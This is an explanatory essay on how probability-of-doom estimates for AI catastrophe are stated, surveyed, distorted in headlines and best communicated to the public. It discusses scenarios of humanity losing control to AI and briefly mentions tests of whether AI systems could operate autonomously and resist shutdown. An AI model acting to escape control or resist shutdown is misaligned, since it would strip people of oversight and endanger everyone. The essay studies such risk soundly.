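# Telling the public the odds of an AI catastrophe, and why people react strongly when developers accept the risk

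## What probability-of-doom estimates are and who has stated them

P(doom) ("probability of doom") is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or another existential catastrophe. AI researchers and company heads give it as a percentage, mostly in interviews and on social media, and general newspapers have carried these figures in headlines since 2023. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, calls the number a best guess and warns that people mean different things by doom. Some mean only that every human dies, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control over society.

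An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance because people have irreversibly lost control to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction in the strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A pandemic that killed several billion people would not meet this definition, nor would the collapse of every government on Earth, if some people survived. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore needs to explain what would kill the survivors. If humanity permanently lost control, everybody might stay alive. Many surveys combine both outcomes in one question, so a respondent who thinks extinction is nearly impossible can still give a high number.

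A probability-of-doom estimate is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk, for example, has given a figure of about 20%. An insurer who says that 20% of new drivers will file a claim within two years has counted the claims of earlier drivers. Musk has no such record to count, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work). His 20% means roughly that he finds a catastrophe as believable as drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Later events would not show whether he had judged well, since even someone who puts the risk at 20% expects humanity to survive.

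Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom journalists call a godfather of AI, gives estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, though he told CNN that anybody who does so is making a wild guess: "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

### Individual estimates

Hinton's latest figure is the most fully specified of the well-known ones because it states both what would happen and by when, which most published figures do not. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and he confirmed that phrasing when asked, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

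| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Period | Date of the statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | September 2026 | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of the AI developer xAI | About 20% | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Axios |
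| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Axios |

"Unstated" here means that Axios printed the figure without that detail. The speaker may have been more exact originally, but most readers see the figure without the detail.

The gaps matter when readers compare rows. Musk's 20% does not show that he is twice as worried as Hinton, because Hinton's 10% covers only the death of every human within the next ten years. If Musk's figure also covered loss of control and the whole century, one person could hold both estimates without contradiction. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a Simon Fraser University chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, includes a warning that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom all vary. It groups people by whether they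 think external control of AI can suffice, not by the size of the number alone.

LeCun gives no percentage in the table and regards any figure as a wild guess, but he sets a rough upper bound by ranking AI well below nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also declines to give a percentage, though he is far more worried about AI. He and Nate Soares put their view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is conditional on companies building superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who accepts it in full but expects governments to stop the companies would still have a low p(doom).

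Employees of the developers (the companies that build the most capable models) have begun to give figures too. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the Czech site SMARTmania summarised in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has also publicly given more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome as high as 25%. These figures are weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that members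 of safety teams are over-represented.

### What groups of experts answer

Surveys partly avoid the problem that public estimates come only from people who choose to speak up. Two recent surveys produced very different medians (the median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size).

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

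Respondents' comments show how much their answers depended on what they took "disempowerment" to mean. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still shaped it, even if no humans of today's kind were around. The question also did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. So the 25% is a p(doom) only if AI accounts for most of it, which is a fair assumption for this audience but still an assumption.

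The other sample is far larger. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

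In each round of its survey, AI Impacts uses the same wording to ask researchers the general question of how probable they consider "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, with no end date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reprints the question. In the latest round, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question (1,489 answers), 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

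Researchers' estimates varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That may overstate the disagreement, since half the answers fall between those two figures, but a 25-fold range is too wide to call a consensus.

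The safety leaders' figure of 25% may be higher than the researchers' 10% partly because the summit question didn't specify a cause, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. More than a year also passed between the two surveys, and AI systems improved quickly in that time. The different time periods cannot explain the gap, because a catastrophe before 2100 would also count under the open-ended question, which should, if anything, draw higher answers.

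Most of the gap probably comes from who took part. People rarely build a career on preventing existential catastrophe unless they already think it fairly likely, and those who think it remote are seldom invited to such a summit or want to go. Researchers only had to publish a paper to enter the AI Impacts sample. That sample has its own bias, though. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and AI Impacts suspects that the survey under-represents staff of the leading developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find researchers' addresses.

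A much less expert audience has given a higher estimate than either group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the original question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The study attributes much of the difference to self-selection. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis and asked people to choose a band instead of giving their own number, and the surveys were more than two years apart.

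A researcher can put the odds of extinction or disempowerment at one in ten and still worry more about other problems, such as deepfakes. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern.

### From forum shorthand to headline

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "P(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to put explicit probabilities on hard questions. The term remained a convenient shorthand among people who knew each other's assumptions or could ask about them. The problem of comparing estimates of different events was already familiar to them. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an early survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter compared the answers with estimates from a conference held around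 2008. The commenter noted that the conference attendees had estimated only the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which leaves out later catastrophes and those that people survive, but doubted that this explained the difference in the numbers.

The shorthand reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Hinton, began to speak about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the document that did most to make the subject respectable that year, a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the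 signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei and executives of Microsoft also signed, though *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a forum announcement from the same day, notes that Meta was absent.

The Center deliberately kept the statement short. In the preamble, quoted by DW in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement should help. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Because the statement gave no percentage or date, scientists who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside those who put it at 50%. The Center's own headline went further, describing the risk of extinction from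 AI as "on scale with nuclear war". That is a claim about the size of the risk, whereas the signatories had endorsed a claim about its priority.

Percentages soon appeared in the general press, also with changes. When AI Impacts published its 2023 round, the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* dropped disempowerment from the outcome being estimated and added superintelligence, which the survey's general question does not mention. Katja Grace, one of the survey's authors, said at the time that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more informative than the exact percentage. Scientific American's opinion piece *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the question was framed.

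By September 2026, the estimate itself had become news. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the Los Angeles Times ran an article headlined *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary above the article gave the period as "this decade", but Hubinger, whose estimate the headline was based on, had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036.

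### Estimating, accepting and imposing a risk

Suppose a hydrologist inspects a dam and reports a 10% chance that it will fail within ten years. She has estimated a risk. If the owner reads her report and keeps the reservoir full, he accepts the risk. If a town lies in the valley below, he also imposes it on people he has not asked. Most people would judge him quite differently if he were the only person living below the dam and so imposed the risk on nobody else.

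A person's p(doom) is only an estimate of risk and does not show how much risk they would accept. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI development went faster, 29% chose the present pace and 34% a slower one. Half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, so many of that half presumably did not want to slow down.

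Estimating a risk, accepting it and imposing it on others are harder to tell apart when the head of an AI developer gives the estimate. She may say openly that the company will go ahead despite the risk. More often, she names the risk, the company carries on, and listeners infer that she accepts it. She may disagree, for example because she believes her company makes a catastrophe less likely. Whatever she says, the company is imposing the risk on others, because any catastrophe of this kind would fall on people who never agreed to the work.

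When Coxon resigned, he complained that the companies are "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times. He does think the danger is large, but here he is objecting to the companies imposing the risk on other people, and that objection would apply at 2% as well as at 20%. An executive who replies that the true figure is lower doesn't address it.

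## Deciding what the number refers to and whether to give one

Before stating a p(doom), a speaker should settle six things, because listeners fill in whatever the speaker leaves out, and not all in the same way.

1. Name the event. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, prints two figures that the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2023. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time at 46%. Someone who hears only the 46% and pictures mass death will more than double Christiano's estimate of it. The cause needs naming too. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that if somebody used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, the direct hazard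 would be the virus. The speaker has to say whether that counts as an AI catastrophe.

2. Give the period, with a start and an end. Christiano's ten years begin when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so his figures are not forecasts for 2033. A missing end date matters just as much. If the yearly risk stays constant, 10% by the end of 2036 means about 1% a year, while 10% by 2100 means about 0.14% a year. A listener who hears a bare 10% may assume either.

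3. Say what the figure assumes society will do. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called extinction a coin toss, "especially given the approach we are taking right now". If a headline drops those words, readers get a forecast that seems to hold whatever governments do.

4. Say whose belief it is. Readers who see an employee's figure next to her job title may assume that her company calculated it. There is also a less obvious problem. Suppose her own reasoning leads her to 30%, but she says 10% because colleagues she respects say less. If they have adjusted towards one another in the same way, a listener who treats five of them as five independent opinions is over-counting.

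5. Say how the speaker reached it. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind introduced her 20% with "off the top of my head". Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10% to 90% that his interviewer had just proposed. Printed as percentages, both look like the result of a calculation.

6. Report how widely informed people differ. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, put doom at 70% in 2023 and thought anyone below about 20% very unreasonable. That would include at least half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey, whose median was 10%. Listeners who hear only his figure may take it for the experts' figure.

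### A worked example

Here is an invented example. A forecaster called Anna splits the question of extinction into three steps, all within the next ten years. She gives a probability of 0.5 that some company builds superintelligence. If one does, she thinks people lose control of it with probability 0.4. If they lose control, she thinks every human dies with probability 0.5. Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened, so she can multiply them:

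0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%

The first two steps alone give a 20% chance of losing control, which is also an existential catastrophe if people never regain it. Anna could therefore quote either 10% or 20% as her p(doom) without changing her beliefs. Her calculation leaves out other routes to extinction, such as a terrorist using a weaker AI to make a virus, so her total for extinction from AI should be somewhat above 10%.

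Now suppose that governments slow development down and safety research has time to catch up. Anna thinks this would cut the chance of losing control from 0.4 to 0.15:

0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.0375, or 3.75%

A slowdown would probably also make superintelligence within ten years less likely. The example keeps the probability of this first step at 0.5, partly for simplicity and partly because some of the reduction would come only from delaying the danger past the ten years.

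If a journalist asks Anna for one number, she has to weight the two results by how likely she thinks a slowdown is. If she puts the chance of a slowdown at 20%, her answer is 0.2 × 3.75% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.75%. Her colleague Ben also says 8.75%, but he believes a slowdown would make no difference. A legislator who hears only their figures can't tell that they disagree about the bill he is considering. And if Anna became more hopeful about politics and raised the chance of a slowdown to 80%, her figure would fall to 5%, even though her view of the technology hadn't changed.

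In a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving a single probability, which they call defeatist. One person may give a high figure because she thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks it can but won't. If most people who give high figures mean that the world won't, but their listeners assume that it can't, the figures could discourage the action that would have prevented the disaster.

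Anna's three probabilities are guesses, and small changes in them compound. If she would accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8 for the first step, 0.1 to 0.8 for the second and 0.1 to 0.9 for the third, the product could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 58%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an AI forecasting contest, argues that averages mislead when the steps are this uncertain. His best single estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he prefers to show the whole spread. For example, if nine of ten equally believable accounts of how AI works imply a 1% risk and the tenth implies a 91% risk, the average is 10%, though no account implies a risk near that. Somebody weighing expected losses can still use the average, but the spread shows that finding out which account is true would be very valuable.

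Adding more steps doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. A cautious forecaster who never gives any single step more than 80% will get at most 41% after four steps and 11% after ten, whatever the subject.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, tried to find out whether people give such different numbers only because they have never argued them through properly. From June to October, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and 80 were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

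Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. The organisers could not practically wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive reasons.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (more than a tenth of humanity dies) | 20% | 9% |
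| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the third from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so quoting these medians as current opinion would be misleading.

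Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits that explanation. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run.

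However, the tournament was not an ideal test of debate. Commenters on the announcement, some of them participants, noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that much of the discussion took place in slow written threads. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously.

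In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, who had eight weeks and could also talk by video. Half were "concerned" about AI and half were "skeptics". The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants, so neither median represents a wider population.

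The two sides also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, would find that AI could operate on its own and resist shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between them.

Changing the question closed far more of the gap between the two groups. The organisers had defined an existential catastrophe for this project as extinction or an almost permanent collapse of the economy or the population, beginning before 2100. When they asked instead about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low human well-being alongside extinction, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore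 about how soon and how completely it would destroy humanity. The groups still differed on other points, including how well society would respond.

By the second half of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with forecasters' views of the long-term risks. The results so far give no good reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

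### The case against giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argued from the start that no track record could settle the matter. In their view, a forecaster can convince a skeptic by counting similar past cases, using a reliable theory, or showing that her past judgements were good.

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether a superintelligence is possible or controllable. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid wiping out humanity either, but they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones because they know how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable law for the technical progress and politics that AI risk depends on.

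The remaining basis for a number is the forecaster's good judgement, which is hard to verify for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. They calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. It would take around a hundred million with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score, two common ways to grade forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high.

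Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these figures in public policy, where a government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden. They don't mind forecasts as an academic exercise and accept that companies may find them useful. They also doubt that the figures communicate much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times the figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

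The argument is strong against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement, but it is weaker as a reason to leave AI alone, because low estimates have no better basis than high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, though a reader of the essay objected that their doubts about forecasting should make them less sure of that. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if people must use the tournament's figures, they should prefer the superforecasters', since experts usually forecast worse, but the 38 settled questions do not support that preference.

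Another reader objected to conditional estimates, arguing that probabilities are useless for AI because it has no baseline without human intervention. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, then estimate what deflecting it would achieve. AI, however, exists only through human activity, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. The reader's conclusion seems too strong, since a forecaster can still compare two policies, such as present law and a licensing system, without such a baseline.

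Some people who are very worried about AI also want to drop the term p(doom). They argue that using it has become a sign of belonging to one community and that it sounds strange to everyone else, so conversations about AI soon turn into arguments about what probability means. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards. Both think even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field, so they see little point in comparing 20% with 40%.

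Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, declines to give a figure because, she says, it would be a guess. In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) asked her about the odds of extinction, and she said, "It's not zero."

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes giving two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, instead of one probability. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. The gap between the two numbers shows how much is unknown, which a single probability conceals. For AI, the gap would presumably be very wide. Giving both numbers is more honest, but a minister making a decision still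 needs a rule for acting on them.

### The case for giving one

"Not zero" is true whether the risk is one in a billion or nine in ten, so Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky could both say it. Listeners will probably guess how large the risk is, and they may well assume that an executive who gives no figure isn't worried, especially if she goes on to talk about diseases AI might cure. Ibrahim made that assumption less likely by adding that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

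More alarming words can hide just as much disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, one skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The skeptics and the more worried group could both have told a reporter that the danger was too high, and the reporter would not have learned that their medians were 0.12% and 20%. Another skeptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Asking people for their figures, and then for the policies they think follow, shows where they disagree and where they agree.

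Numbers also let us see when people change their minds, and why. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Nobody would have noticed the change if they had only called the risk "serious".

Defenders of forecasting also point to Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still confident that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for giving numerical forecasts of wars, because wars have many precedents and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. It is a much weaker argument for giving a p(doom), which can't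 be based on many precedents or checked soon.

A speaker can partly make up for this by saying in advance what would change her estimate. In one of the institute's illustrations, a participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a certain event by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Although nobody can check the 25% itself, anyone can check in 2030 whether the event happened and whether she changed her estimate as she said she would.

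Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has measured the risk. But a speaker who believes it is 10% doesn't inform the public better by saying "some risk". She can give the figure, call it a guess and explain how she reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence.

### Choosing between a point, a range, a conditional pair and no number

The right form depends mostly on how the listener will use the answer. A speaker can start at the top of this table and use the first row that fits. The last column shows what Anna would say about extinction within ten years.

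| Form | When to use it | Anna's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No number | The speaker can't name the event and the period, or has no view beyond other people's published figures | "I can't give you a figure, but I think it's likely enough that governments should act." |
| Conditional pair | The listener can influence what companies or governments do | "About 10% if companies carry on as they are, and about 4% if governments slow them down." |
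| Point | Somebody will combine, compare or score the answers, as in a survey or a tournament | "About 9%." |
| Range | All other cases | "Anywhere from under 1% to more than 50%." |

Voters can influence governments, so a speaker addressing the general public will usually need to give the conditional pair. If she thinks, like Ben, that a slowdown would change nothing, she should still give both figures and say they are the same. A speaker who gives a range should make clear whether it describes her own uncertainty or the disagreement among experts. A speaker who gives no number should say what she thinks people ought to do, so that nobody takes her silence to mean the risk is small.

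## Choosing words, figures and comparisons

### Words

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people behind the warning, what odds they had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him the same question. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, reports that one had been thinking of odds of 20 to 80 and another of 80 to 20. They had agreed on the text without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely. The board of an AI developer could likewise approve the phrase "a serious risk of extinction" with one director thinking of 2% and another of 40%.

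Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to tie each phrase to a number. They dropped their first chart, which had eleven phrases, because their evidence never justified such fine distinctions. The second had five: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of several points either way. They also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events to which they could not assign odds, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Some colleagues laughed at the chart, others found its precision bogus, and Kent gave up hope of a fixed vocabulary.

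In the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability above 66%, "unlikely" one below 33%, and "very unlikely" one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words. Others could open the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

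| Term | Panel's definition | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The median reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing when the terms appeared without numbers. Even with "less than 10%" or a narrower range printed beside "very unlikely", more than half of readers gave a best estimate above 10%. The wording of the sentences may explain some of this, since the researchers had reworded a few into double negatives ("very unlikely that hot extremes ... will not continue"). But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

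The pattern also holds outside Illinois. Budescu, Por and colleagues ran a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. In every sample, people's readings were closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of respondents read the terms as the panel meant them. Showing them the numbers as well raised this to 40%, which still left most readers outside the intended range.

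A 10% chance of extinction is at the upper limit of the panel's "very unlikely", which covers only chances below 10% in the 2007 definition but includes 10% in the later guidance. On Kent's chart, 10% falls under "almost certainly not". The median among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security was 25%, which the panel would call "unlikely".

These scales rank events by probability alone, so they use the same words for a rainy weekend and for human extinction. Their label for 10% therefore doesn't show that a 10% risk of extinction is small. In everyday speech, "very unlikely" usually also implies that nobody needs to prepare. Kent saw this problem and warned readers that even if his office called it "almost certain" that Castro would *not* shoot down an American spy plane, there was still an appreciable chance that he would.

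The choice of phrase also affects which outcome people think about. "It is very unlikely that AI will kill everyone" and "there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" can express the same belief, but the first draws attention to survival and the second to death. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that verbal probabilities can imply recommendations for action in this way. Describing a 10% risk as "very unlikely" may therefore mislead listeners in two ways, since they may guess a number well above 10% and still conclude that they can ignore the risk.

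Researchers disagree about whether to keep probability words when a number is given. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) recommends always giving both, because some readers prefer words and others prefer figures. He also wants the IPCC to redraw its categories to fit ordinary usage. In Australian and British samples, a scale based on American usage matched about 40% of readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own scale.

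Mandel and Irwin tested probabilities expressed in words, numbers or both on 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Numbers worked better than words on all three measures, and adding words to the numbers did not help further. Mandel and Irwin also cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People who read "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk, and those who also read "common" overestimated it far more.

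So a speaker who has a number loses little by leaving out the adjective. She may be tempted to keep the adjective and leave out the number instead. Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in figures. Speakers may prefer words because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong.

### Percentages, "1 in 10" and frequencies

"10%", "1 in 10" and "10 out of 100" are the same number, but percentages are the easiest to compare. "1 in 12" is a smaller risk than "1 in 8" even though 12 is larger than 8, so a listener has to reverse the order of the numbers to rank the risks.

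Stating every risk as a number out of 100 solves that problem, though some people will still misunderstand. In *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, researchers taught parents to read risks as "chances in 100", then described a bad driver with 33 chances in 100 of an accident and a careful driver with 1 chance in 100. When asked which driver had the lower risk, 11% of the parents answered incorrectly, although all of them answered correctly after more explanation.

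"1 in 10" has another disadvantage when the subject is extinction. In medicine it normally describes a share of patients, such as the one in ten who get a side effect, so someone who hears of "a 1 in 10 risk from AI" may picture a tenth of humanity dying. The speaker can prevent this by saying who would die, as in "a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone". She should be careful with expected deaths for the same reason. Ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million, which is a legitimate figure in a cost-benefit calculation, but a person who gives extinction a 10% chance expects either no deaths from this cause or eight billion.

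Doctors often explain risks with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within a group, such as "of 1,000 women who have this test, 10 have cancer". They make it easier to follow a probability that depends on another one. The invented forecaster Anna could present her three steps to extinction like this:

- Take 100 possible futures. In 50 of them, some company builds superintelligence within ten years.
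- In 20 of those 50, people lose control of it.
- In 10 of those 20, every human dies.

Many listeners will find this easier than 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, and they can see where the 10% comes from. But it also makes Anna's guess look more like a measurement. A doctor's figures for 1,000 women come from counting how many real women had cancer. Anna can't count futures, because there is only one world and it will either lose all its people or not. If she says "in 10 out of 100 futures", a listener may reasonably think that she ran a simulation or looked at similar civilisations. She should say "I imagine 100 futures" and make clear that the counts are her own judgement.

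People may hear a correct figure and still not know whether to worry. *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information* describes interviews in which people saw their own ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer and said what level they would consider high. Their answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. The most common was 10%, which seven people chose, and over half of them all weren't clear about why they had picked their number. These risks were to one person, from cancers that are often treatable, so the answers don't carry over to extinction. But they suggest that one listener may find a 10% risk alarming while another finds it low, even when both understand the figure.

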